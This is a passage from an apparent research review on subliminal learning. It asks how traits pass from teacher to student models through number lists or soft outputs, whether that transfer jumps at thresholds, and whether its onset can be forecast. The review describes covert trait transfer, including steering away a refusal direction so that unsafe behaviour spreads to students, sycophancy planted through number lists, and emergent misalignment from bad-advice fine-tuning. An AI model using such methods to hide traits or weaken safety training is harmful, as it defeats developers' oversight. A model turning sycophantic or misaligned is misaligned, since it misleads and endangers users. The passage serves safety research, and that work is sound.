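Transfer occurred far more often than expected by chance in every row. Among Pythia pairs that shared only an architecture and corpus, 19 percent of students scored above every control, compared with about 2 percent expected by chance. The medians include only the students that beat the controls. Most students in these Pythia pairs did not beat the controls, and half of those that did gained less than one percentage point. A few gained far more, so an average over a handful of runs could easily miss the transfer or exaggerate it.

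Transfer falls most steeply between a student that is the same model as the teacher and one that is a closely related model. For dog preferences in Pythia, same-model students gained an average of 38 points more than students that shared only the teacher's initial weights. Sharing initial weights still helped in Pythia, but Tang and colleagues detected no benefit from it in OLMo.

Tang and colleagues accidentally showed how sensitive the same-model advantage is when they retrained Pythia-160M on different hardware, using the original initial weights, data order and version of the training code. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders. Small numerical differences that accumulated over pretraining had probably moved the two sets of weights apart.

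The strongest cross-model results in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the risk in ordinary distillation. There was almost no such damage in OLMo.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a larger pair of models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B students trained on the same million lists of numbers, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training, while Qwen students did so in 57 to 80 percent. Each setting was run only once, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

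### Soft outputs across models

Soft distillation transferred traits between different models much more easily. Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary text and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. Among Pythia-160M models, students from a different base gained about as much as students from the teacher's own base. A preference for bears also passed between models of different sizes and families in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of them the student gained more than it did from a teacher built on its own base.

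Much of this transfer probably comes from the teacher's probability for "bear" itself. When the loss covered only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, with animal names removed, some transfer remained if teacher and student were the same model, but almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Starting from the same model therefore seems to matter most when the training signal excludes the trait's own words.

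All these pairs also had compatible tokenizers, and the loss covered only tokens with the same meaning in both models. This shared vocabulary is a direct form of compatibility between output layers, but the experiment did not vary it.

### Good teachers and good students

Compatibility also depends on which model is the teacher. In the soft-distillation experiments, Pythia-160M passed the bear preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little of it from any of them. A single similarity score, such as the distance between the two models' weights, cannot explain this, because it is the same in both directions.

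Tang and colleagues also paired checkpoints from different points in one model's pretraining, using number lists. They described the transfer M from teacher checkpoint t to student checkpoint s as

M(t, s) ≈ a(t) · b(s) + c · exp(−|t − s|/L)

Here a measures how well a checkpoint teaches, b measures how well it learns, and the last term adds a bonus for checkpoints that are close together, with c setting the bonus's size and L its range. The formula accounted for 95 to 98 percent of the variation in 13 Pythia grids. The product of a and b alone accounted for 85 to 97 percent, so most of the variation in these grids came from the separate abilities of teacher and student. The formula worked less well for one of four OLMo models, where some pairs of checkpoints had effects specific to that pair.

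When transfer depends on the product of a teacher factor and a student factor, it is weak whenever either factor is small. So if transfer fails between one pair of models, we cannot tell whether the teacher or the student was responsible, and the same teacher might still affect another student.

### Low-rank training is optional

Most number-list experiments train the student through a low-rank adapter, so transfer might require one. Tang and colleagues tested this with dog and lion preferences in Pythia-160M, training on 10,000 number lists for 20 epochs. With low-rank training, plain gradient descent transferred the preference at least as well as AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but needed a learning rate several hundred times higher.

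When all the weights were trained, AdamW produced no transfer at any of eight learning rates, while plain gradient descent did. The effect was weaker than with low-rank training, especially for lions, and came with a substantial loss of language ability. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer with plain gradient descent, possibly because the learning rate was too low. The choice of optimiser and learning rate can therefore prevent transfer even between fully compatible models.

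### The tokens that carry the preference

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the signal in hard distillation to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens. These make up around five percent of all tokens, according to Brockers and colleagues' account of the work, and leaving them out of the loss removed most of the transfer. Early layers mattered most, and fine-tuning just one of them was enough for a student to acquire the preference.

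Divergence tokens may explain why a different base model weakens transfer. A slight preference can change the predicted token only where two continuations are almost equally likely, and a different model will have many of these near-ties at other points in the text. The prediction at each near-tie changes abruptly, but a growing preference would change different predictions at different strengths, so the total effect could still be smooth. This explanation goes beyond what Schrodi and colleagues tested.

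They also found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed transfer. Hadley and Gultepe see this as evidence for accidental connections, which would be disrupted by rewording even if the meaning stayed the same.

Results from Pythia complicate that account. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a teacher's replies, then filled new lists with random draws from those frequencies. The new lists kept no link between a number and its prompt or neighbours, yet they preserved 40 to 92 percent of same-model transfer in Pythia, compared with 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies removed most of the transfer.

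List length partly explains the Pythia result. The teachers in that comparison usually wrote little more than one number per reply, so the random draws destroyed hardly any sequence information. The randomly drawn lists also had about ten numbers each, which gave the student more samples of the same frequencies. With one random number per list, dog transfer in Pythia-160M fell from 62 to 29 percent of the original.

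### From numbers to pictures

A preference can also spread to a part of the system that played no role in training. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both text and images, only on lists of numbers. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated images moved towards those of images showing the teacher's trait. For animals and colours, the average shift after 10,000 lists was 0.81 percent of the distance between the trait and similar concepts. After 100,000 lists, it was 5.44 percent.

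They then used the students as text encoders for an image generator, Qwen-Image, without changing the generator. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature.", a cat student raised the share of cat pictures by 8.9 percentage points. Colour students raised the share of their colour by only 0.6 points, even though their internal representations had also shifted. The generator took its colours from single words such as "dress", and a small constant shift across all words was not enough to change the colours. A gradual internal change can leave one kind of output almost unchanged while it alters another.

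Students mainly picked up the teacher's topic rather than its attitude toward that topic. Students whose teacher hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 percent of their answers, compared with 42 percent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 percent for the original model.

Teacher and student had the same base model throughout, so the transfer was between modalities, not between models. The generator plays a role similar to the fixed class head in the digit experiments. It was never trained on the student's new representations, but they had changed so little that it could still use them.

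### A dial with a steep first turn

This evidence suggests that compatibility between teacher and student is a matter of degree, though most of the transfer effect disappears between identical models and close relatives. The class head in the digit experiments comes closest to an all-or-nothing requirement, but small errors in it reduce transfer only slightly.

Failures of transfer between unrelated models are therefore weaker evidence than they first seemed. The Nemotron student's result of 9.5 percent rules out a large gain in letter counting, but not a gain of a fraction of a point. Tang and colleagues needed thousands of students to establish effects of that size. A developer who switches to another base model can expect much weaker transfer through number lists, but cannot assume it is zero. Switching gives less protection if the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities.

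No experiment has yet varied the similarity of two language models in small steps and repeated the test at several model sizes. The work on pretraining checkpoints comes closest, and there the extra transfer between more similar checkpoints fits a smooth exponential decay. A sharp threshold could still exist between models that are less similar than these checkpoints.

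## Do measured transfer curves jump?

A trait can seem to appear suddenly even when its cause grows at a constant rate. Suppose that a student names an owl with probability p, and that the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise linearly with the amount of training data, taking p from 3 to 90 percent. After a quarter, half and three quarters of the data, p is about 11, 35 and 69 percent. The first quarter of the data therefore adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 34, although the log-odds rise equally in both. This happens because a small increase in log-odds changes the probability almost nine times as much at 50 percent as at 3 percent.

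A threshold makes the change look even sharper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that if a score rises smoothly but a benchmark reports only whether it exceeds some threshold, the reported result jumps from 0 to 1. In the owl example, a researcher who recorded only whether the probability exceeded one half would see no change until 61 percent of the way, when the result would jump from 0 to 1.

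### The dispute over metrics

Researchers have debated this since 2023, mostly over abilities that appear as language models get larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent leaps come from the choice of metric. Under exact-match scoring, for example, a model that gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability 70, 80 or 90 percent gets the whole answer right about 3, 11 or 35 percent of the time. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), most of the leaps became smooth curves when Schaeffer and colleagues replotted them with continuous metrics, though they accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

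*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks scores on multiple-choice exams during pretraining. Accuracy improves only once the pretraining loss falls below a certain value. The probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) begin to improve at the same loss.

A continuous metric can still mislead, as the owl probability does when it bends under a steady rise in log-odds. But this effect can't easily explain the exam results. A model that guesses among four options starts at 25 percent, where a steady rise in log-odds already increases the probability at three quarters of its maximum rate. If the probability stays flat there, the log-odds are probably flat too, unless gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

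The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues scored emergence, which was to divide the total rise by the typical step between neighbouring models. For four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, this method gives 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, even though the last step is 70 points. The last step also stands out in log-odds, where the three steps are 0.7, 0.8 and 3.6.

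*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the dispute is also about whether a metric captures real mastery of a task. A similar question applies to metrics for unwanted traits. Users see a model's answers, not its log-odds, so a steep rise in harmful answers matters to them whatever its cause, but the cause does matter to a developer who wants to extrapolate from a small run.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, showed that both sides had paid too little attention to random seeds. They trained small transformers on addition, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. Successful runs appeared abruptly at a minimum size, and their share then rose gradually with size, but the most common result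 switched from failure to success at a larger size. Someone who trained a single model at each size could therefore see either a jump or a smooth curve, depending on the seeds.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. The team also randomised the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times and retrained each version on news mixed with exam questions. With 5 percent exam questions, most versions scored near zero. At 10 percent, the versions again split into two groups, and above 20 percent every version scored at about the guessing rate or better. A jump in one run can therefore be real even though its location depends partly on chance.

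### Four tests for a real transition

The most direct test is to check for finite-size rounding by measuring whether the rise gets steeper in larger models. A second test is to train students in the same way with different random seeds and see whether their outcomes form two separate groups. Near a jump, two states are stable, so each student should settle in one or the other, with few in between. If transfer is gradual, the students should scatter around a single value. Two or three seeds are too few to tell these patterns apart.

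The third test is whether the result depends on the student's training history. Near a jump, a student tends to stay in its current state, so raising a control parameter and then lowering it should give a different result from never raising it. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports such an effect in preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training with a high value of one setting damaged the model's capabilities, and the damage could persist after the setting was lowered.

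However, fine-tuned models can depend on their training history without any transition. The linear student with 1,000 weights acquires a tenth of the trait from 100 examples. If it first trains on 1,000 examples and then on 100, it keeps the whole trait, because it already matches the teacher on every input and the last 100 examples don't change it. Dependence on history is good evidence of a jump only if it appears within a limited range of the control parameter and disappears outside it.

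Finally, something inside the model should change at the same point as its behaviour. For animal preferences, the cosine between the student's and the teacher's steering vectors is a natural measure because it doesn't depend on a cut-off applied to the answers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, this cosine rose steadily during training.

A kink can pass the tests of size and internal change, but it should fail the other two because, apart from mirror images, only one state is stable on each side of it.

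### A threshold in Llama-2

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) make the clearest claim of a threshold in transfer, in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened the safety training of two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by subtracting a direction associated with refusing from each teacher's activations while it answered. This direction is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They controlled the amount of weakening by multiplying the direction by a number called the steering strength before subtracting it.

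At each steering strength, the teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the same model was trained on the answers that passed a quality filter. König and colleagues then gave every teacher and student 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the replies were unsafe. They define the transfer ratio as the student's increase in unsafe replies over a control student, divided by the teacher's increase over the same model without steering.

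| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.05 | 4% | 5% | 3% | 7% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

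König and colleagues conclude that Llama-2 has a sharp threshold between 0.15 and 0.20, while transfer in Qwen2.5 is continuous. (The ratios at 0.05 mean little, because each depends on a single extra unsafe reply.)

The Llama-2 student's increase from 5 percent at strength 0.15 to 25 percent at strength 0.20 is well outside sampling error. With 100 prompts, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 2 to 11 percent and 17.5 to 34.3 percent, respectively. It is less certain that almost nothing transferred below the threshold. If we treat the control student's rate as exact, these intervals give transfer ratios of 0 to 0.21 at 0.15 and 0.17 to 0.35 at 0.20, and the two ranges overlap.

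The Llama-2 teacher also changes abruptly. Its unsafe replies go from 14 to 45 to 94 percent in two steps, so its student has much more to copy. A smooth rule, in which the student's log-odds rise half as fast as the teacher's, is enough to explain the results. The best fit gives about 1, 2, 3, 7, 25 and 32 percent for the Llama-2 students, compared with the measured 2, 3, 1, 5, 25 and 33. The differences are within sampling error.

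The same kind of rule fits Qwen2.5, with a slightly steeper slope of 0.57. The two models differ mainly in their starting level. When the teacher gives unsafe replies half the time, the fitted rule gives 8 percent for the Llama-2 student and 24 percent for the Qwen2.5 student. Llama-2's safety training may well reduce transfer to its students, as König and colleagues suggest, but it could do so without a threshold. Six data points are also too few to prove the smooth rule.

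König and colleagues argue that a weak signal in the data can't explain Llama-2's threshold, because Qwen2.5 students picked up the trait at the same mild steering strengths. But the same strength can produce different signals in the two models. At a strength of 0.10, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave 23 percent unsafe replies and the Llama-2 teacher gave 14 percent, and the two steering directions can differ in length.

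The experiment has one student per strength and one size per model family, so it can't show how the curve changes with model size or varies across seeds. Training twenty Llama-2 students at a single strength between 0.15 and 0.20 would help a lot. If there is a jump, they should split into one group near 5 percent and another near 25 percent. If transfer is gradual, most should land in between. The sampling error with 100 prompts is only about three or four percentage points, so the two patterns would look quite different.

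### Learning a preference through a few components

Li and colleagues varied how much of the internal state of a teacher with a preference for cats the student was trained to match. They randomly picked k of the 3,584 components in Qwen2.5-7B's final layer and trained the student for 3,000 steps to match the teacher on only those components. They repeated the sweep with two random seeds.

| Components matched | Answers naming cats |
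|---|---|
| 500 | about 88% |
| 2 to 5 | 50–63% |
| 1 | about 6% |
| None (no biased teacher) | about 3% |

The teacher named cats 90.1 percent of the time. Li and colleagues describe the decline as smooth, unlike the steep rise in their digit network between 1 and 10 auxiliary outputs.

That description fits the curve from 3,584 components down to about 100, where little changes. Below that, the two networks look more alike than the contrast suggests. The language model gains more than half of the total effect from its first five components, and most of that gain comes when the second is added. The drop at k = 1 could be partly chance, because with two seeds the result probably depends on only two randomly chosen components. The test covers one language model, so it can't show whether any part of the curve sharpens with model size. It also holds the amount of data and the strength of the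 trait fixed, so the smooth part of the curve isn't evidence against a threshold in either.

### A breaking point at 250 examples

Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) claim in *Subliminal Corruption* that transfer goes through a phase transition as the amount of data changes. They studied sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false statement, in GPT-2, a small model by current standards. They trained one copy of GPT-2 to correct such statements and another to agree with them, which the second copy then did more than 90 percent of the time. The student started as a copy of the corrective model and was trained on number lists written by the sycophantic one.

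With 250 lists, the student's sycophancy rate reached about 94 percent, a rise of more than 50 points. It then stayed within about 10 points of that level up to 8,000 lists. Vir and Bhatnagar conclude that alignment fails at a critical amount of data.

The measurements are too coarse to establish a jump. The two smallest data sets had 100 and 250 lists, so an ordinary S-curve could complete most of its rise between them. The "breaking point" is the smallest data set at which the student is 5 percent more sycophantic than the original GPT-2. Any curve that rises far enough has such a point, including the one in the owl example, which passes 5 points above its starting value 18 percent of the way along.

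The metric is another weakness. A small sentence-embedding model scored the answers by similarity. Training on number lists may also have changed how the student wrote, and this method could count that change as sycophancy. Reasoning scores fell by about 25 percent in all the models, including controls trained on harmless lists, so the fine-tuning did some general damage.

Vir and Bhatnagar also compared the weights of the poisoned and control students. Each student's weights had moved about 40 to 45 from their common start, and the two ended about 35 apart. Vir and Bhatnagar take this as proof that the two moved in very similar directions, but these distances imply an angle of roughly 50 degrees between the directions. Neither result shows a sudden internal change at 250 lists. Repeating the experiment with several seeds at 125, 150, 175 and 200 lists would take little compute because the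 model is small.

### Spikes and reversals during training

Other experiments follow a trait through a single training run. *Liminal Training* reports that two small Qwen2.5 models acquired traits in a spike within the first 10 to 20 steps. A larger study by some of the same researchers, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026), complicates this finding. It tracked five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using three seeds per setting. It measured the probability that an answer would begin with the teacher's animal, averaged over 50 questions, so the measure had no cut-off.

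Some traits spiked and then faded, some reversed, and some never transferred. A spike that fades is poor evidence of a jump to a new stable state, because a student in that state should stay there while training on the same data.

In the number-list experiments, the average rise in the animal's probability was −0.2 points for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 3.4 for the one with 3 billion and 9.1 for the one with 7 billion. Transfer seems stronger in larger models, although the uncertainties are about 5 points for the two larger ones. These figures are averages over all checkpoints, so they don't measure how sharp the rise is.

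Yanagisawa and colleagues also varied the strength of a penalty that keeps the student's outputs close to those of the original model. Across six strengths from 0.0001 to 10, both the trait and task performance increased smoothly as the penalty weakened. But these results combine several models and animals. If each had a threshold at a different strength, averaging them could produce the same smooth curve.

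*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* finds a pattern that looks more like the physics of specialisation. Zhao and Zhong trained Qwen2.5-7B students on number lists from teachers that each favoured one of 30 colours. At intervals during training, they measured how much the log-probability of every colour had changed in every student, which gave a 30 × 30 matrix each time. They summarised each matrix by its effective rank, which is 1 when all the students have changed in the same pattern, differing at most in size or sign.

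The effective rank rose from 1.09 at step 43 to 4.74 by step 471. At first, almost every student moved away from blue, the original model's usual answer, whichever colour its teacher favoured. The students began to differ according to their teacher's colour later. This resembles a committee machine, whose units first learn the average of the teacher's units and then diverge from one another.

But a linear student would also learn strong, shared directions before weak, specific ones, with no plateau or threshold. Some of the early shift may come from fine-tuning on number lists, because the matrix compares each student with the original model rather than with a control student.

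The later differences don't always favour the teacher's colour, either. In students of a teacher that loved vermilion, four reddish colours had gained about equally over a control by step 50. By the end, red had gained 10.89 nats (units of natural-log probability), scarlet 6.21 and vermilion 0.16. These students mostly learned red, a more common colour close to their teacher's.

### Transitions in emergent misalignment

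Research on emergent misalignment has gone further in looking for internal signs of a transition. In those studies the harm is visible in the training data, so the results apply to unintended transfer only by analogy.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied models with a rank-1 adapter, whose direction is easy to follow because it has just two vectors. At each step t, they computed the cosine between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t), where v is one of those vectors. The cosine is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses direction, so a short peak marks a sharp turn.

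As *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises the results, models from several families and of several sizes learned the misaligned direction within a narrow window of training steps. The transition appeared both in the adapter's weights and in how misalignment changed with scaling.

The same paper describes work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who defined order parameters for the model's behaviour, such as how aligned a judge model rates its answers. The behaviour changed substantially later than the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push on the weights. A single transition could still explain the lag, since an internal change can happen while the probability of a misaligned answer is still on the flat lower part of its curve. But the lag weakens the internal evidence for a jump, because in a jump the two changes should occur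 together.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the internal signature in Qwen2.5-14B. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. During the first phase, the rank-1 adapter turned sharply at about step 200, but the misalignment rate showed no matching change. The turn did not recur in later phases, when the measure rose and fell regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

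This weakens the claim of an internal transition but doesn't refute it. Arnold and Lörch found a lag, so the behaviour might not have changed at the same step anyway. The later phases are also a weak test, because an adapter that has already learned the misaligned direction may only need to change its length. Still, other researchers can't link the signature to behaviour, so it is not yet a dependable order parameter.

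Rao and colleagues' cycles also test whether the effect of training depends on the model's history. Their safe answers were initially much longer than the risky ones. The misaligned model recovered after only 40 safe examples, then resisted a second round of the risky advice that had misaligned it, which looked like strong dependence on history. When the team matched the answers' lengths, the second round misaligned the model again, and the very fast recovery largely disappeared.

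An apparent jump can also turn out to be gradual when measured more often. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B every two steps while training it on bad medical advice. Hallucination rose from step 2, whereas malicious behaviour began at steps 14 to 16 and grew more gradually. By step 20, the score for malicious behaviour was 31 out of 100 with mildly bad advice and 47 with very bad advice. Had they tested every 25 steps, as Rao and colleagues did, both traits would have seemed to appear at once.

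Cut-offs can also make a steady change look like a jump. Many of these studies, including Rao and colleagues', count an answer as misaligned if a judge model gives it an alignment score below 30 out of 100. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls from 60 to 20 in steps of 10, the share of misaligned answers goes from 0.1 percent to 2, 16, 50 and then 84 percent. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that reported rates depend on the judge, the cut-offs and the choice of questions. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which harmful behaviours had increased, so a single curve may combine several traits that appear at different times.

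The table sets the evidence against the four tests. A dash means no clear result.

| Evidence | Sharper in larger models | Two outcomes across seeds | Dependence on history | Matching internal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| König and colleagues | – | – | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | – | Two seeds, too few | – | – |
| Vir and Bhatnagar | – | – | – | Weights moved, no jump shown |
| Yanagisawa and colleagues | Stronger transfer, sharpness unknown | Three seeds, too few | – | – |
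| *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* | – | – | – | – |
| Emergent misalignment | Seen at several sizes, sharpening unknown | – | Mostly due to answer length | Reported, but not reproduced |

So far, no measured curve for unintended transfer requires a phase transition to explain it, but researchers haven't run most of the experiments that could reveal one. The most informative test would be to vary model size, which is feasible because Yanagisawa and colleagues have already trained students at three sizes of Qwen2.5. Researchers could vary the number of lists at each size and plot the log-odds of the trait. If the width of the rise, divided by the amount of data at its midpoint, kept shrinking as the models grew, the case for a threshold would be much stronger.

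## Can the onset of transfer be forecast before training?

A developer who has a teacher's outputs but has not yet trained a student might want to forecast three things: whether the student will pick up a trait, how strongly, and at what amount of data or strength of the trait it will start to do so. A score that ranks teachers from harmless to risky helps predict how strongly the student will pick up the trait, but it doesn't show where transfer begins to rise sharply for any one teacher. If transfer is gradual, there is no critical value to forecast, only the point where a particular test first detects the trait, and a test with ten times as many questions will detect it with less data or a weaker trait.

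### What a forecast from physics would need

Aubin and colleagues calculated the threshold for the two-unit committee machine, α ≈ 2.04, without training any students. The table lists what such a calculation uses and how much of it is available for a language model.

| What the forecast needs | Two-unit committee machine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Control parameter | Examples per input dimension | Easy to count, but unclear what to count |
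| Effective dimension | Number of inputs | Computable for one steering vector, open for other students |
| Visibility of the trait in the outputs | Follows from the voting rule | First-order estimate from gradients |
| Limits of the training algorithm | Exact equations for AMP | Unknown without training students |

Even the amount of data is ambiguous, since it can mean the number of distinct examples or the total including repeats. In soft-distillation experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, gave about 90 percent of the transfer that 20,000 texts gave, so the number of distinct examples would have been a poor control parameter there.

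The effective dimension is the number of directions that the data must determine. For a student that trains only a steering vector, the learning curve of Chen and colleagues removes the need to guess this number. The student learns half of a component of size a after about 1/(λa²) sampled tokens, and a developer with access to the teacher can compute λ and a in advance. The cross-task susceptibility χ similarly estimates visibility from the starting weights, at least for small classifiers.

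The training algorithm is the hardest part. No equations like those for AMP exist for Adam on a transformer, and changing only the learning rate or adapter rank can stop transfer.

### Teacher strength

The obvious predictor is how strongly the teacher shows the trait. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned 102 copies of Pythia-160M to prefer dogs, using different training settings, and trained a student on number lists from each of these teachers. They ranked the teachers by several predictors and calculated how much of the variation in the students' transfer ranks each predictor explained. They repeated this with students built on six close relatives of Pythia-160M, all of which share its initial weights.

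| Predictor | Same model | Six related models |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's preference for dogs | 73.8% | 12.2–43.8% |
| Teacher's loss of general language ability | 73.1% | 10.5–47.8% |
| Average length of the teacher's lists | 76.5% | 12.5–49.4% |
| Steerability | 63.4% | 10.7–36.8% |

Steerability is how much a steering vector from the teacher raises the student's preference before any training. Once Tang and colleagues had accounted for the teacher's preference, steerability added only 0.3 percentage points. The strong correlation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* was across different animals. The results are therefore compatible if steerability distinguishes animals a model can learn to prefer from those it can't, while the strength of the teacher's preference distinguishes teachers of the same animal.

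List length was a slightly better predictor than preference, probably because short lists were a sign of heavy fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had taught the teachers to stop early, so the median teacher wrote about two numbers per list, compared with nearly 13 for the original model. List length may therefore be useless for predicting transfer from teachers that acquired their trait in another way.

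The percentages also make the forecasts look more precise than they are, because they describe ranks rather than the probabilities themselves. Sixty of the 102 teachers chose dogs with a probability above 0.99, yet their students' probabilities ranged from 0.036 to 0.968. A developer who knew only that a teacher almost always chose dogs could therefore predict very little about its student.

Teachers with the same preference score can produce quite different amounts of transfer, which is another weakness of using that score as a control parameter. In their soft-distillation experiments, Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears using synthetic documents. Stating the preference at the start of each document made teachers about as biased as stating it at the end, but led to much less transfer. Writing the statements in the first person instead of the third strengthened the teacher's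 preference but reduced transfer. A threshold expressed in terms of the preference score would therefore be in different places for different teachers.

Transfer also depends on how far the base model has been pretrained. When Tang and colleagues took both teacher and student from the same pretraining checkpoint and used number lists, transfer was weak at early checkpoints and rose sharply at later ones, with the timing varying between models. Teachers from early checkpoints already had near-perfect preference scores, so those scores could not be used to predict the rise. A safety test on an early checkpoint could easily miss the transfer that appears later.

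Their formula for pairs of checkpoints, which has separate teacher and student factors, comes closer to a quantitative forecast. In cross-validation on Pythia, it explained 90 to 97 percent of the variation in pairs left out of the fit. But the fit requires trained students from many other pairs, so the formula can estimate the remaining pairs only after most have been measured.

### Which trait will the student acquire?

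A forecast that covers only the teacher's trait can miss a larger change in the student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong ranked 30 possible answers by how much each had gained in the student. In 75 percent of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait. If the teacher's trait were emerald, for example, a developer who tested the student only for emerald could overlook a larger shift towards green.

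Zhao and Zhong also compared six predictors that require no student training. The best one uses the average change in activations that the teacher's prompt causes just before the teacher writes numbers. Thirty percent of that change is added to the original model, and the predictor is the resulting shift in the probability of every answer. Its correlation with measured transfer ranged from 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings with Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing how two trait prompts shift the teacher's number frequencies did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.72. Two predictors based on individual numbers associated with a trait had correlations mostly below 0.3.

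These correlations describe the pattern of transfer more than its size. Before calculating them, Zhao and Zhong subtracted each teacher's average effect and each answer's average gain. The subtraction shows clearly which traits go together, but it removes the difference between a teacher with a strong overall effect and one with almost none. All their teachers and students also shared a base model.

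### Estimates from gradients

If transfer is close to linear, gradients should predict the effect of each piece of training data. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, tested this without a teacher. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on uniformly random numbers and estimated, to first order, how much training on each number pushed the model towards or away from naming elephants. They then trained new students with one tenth of the numbers excluded from the loss.

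Students trained without the most pro-elephant tenth of the training data named elephants 1 percent of the time. The rate rose steadily as the excluded tenth became more anti-elephant, reaching 50 percent when the most anti-elephant tenth was left out. Excluding a random tenth gave 18 percent. This graded response fits the linear account well and doesn't depend on a handful of special numbers.

However, the estimates are weaker as forecasts made before training than this suggests, because Long and Paulo had calculated them on a student that had already trained on all the numbers. Estimates from the untrained model could still lower the elephant rate to about 1 percent, but could raise it only to between 25 and 28 percent. This weaker result is some evidence of change during training, but it doesn't prove that the Jacobian J changed, because a training gradient also depends on the model's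 current errors, which change even when J is fixed.

The influential numbers also differed between models, even those trained with the same recipe but different random seeds or data orders. A forecaster would have to redo the calculation for every student.

### Simulating the effect of training

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the original model on the training examples and averaged its activations at the last token. They then added a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. In one case this took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

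| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The panda and UK forecasts are good. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but is far too low. The New York forecast was for a rise, but the rate fell. Fine-tuning in general seems to have caused the fall, because a control student trained on neutral data named the city only 0.8 percent of the time. The biased data raised the rate slightly relative to that control.

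Wang and colleagues compared their method with a keyword search and with GPT-4o, whose instructions explained subliminal learning. Neither detected anything. A forecast of no change is a harder baseline to beat. Over the four targets, its average error is 46 points, and the method's is 40.5. On their four data sets for unsafe behaviour, the corresponding errors are 4.2 and 4.0 points. The method therefore detects a signal in the data that the keyword search and GPT-4o miss, but so far it predicts the size of the change barely better than a forecast of no change.

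The method also leaves the forecaster some freedom. Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and used the best result. In an appendix, they describe the choice as the largest multiple at which the model still wrote coherently. They also set forecasts to zero when the predicted change was small. In a real forecast, the forecaster would need to fix these rules before anyone saw the outcome.

The bigger problem for predicting onset is that an average does not grow with the number of examples. With the multiple set to 2, the Reagan forecast was 17.6 percent with either 4 or 256 examples. Because the forecast hardly depends on the amount of data, the method cannot predict how much data a trait needs.

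### Traits that the data contain but the student misses

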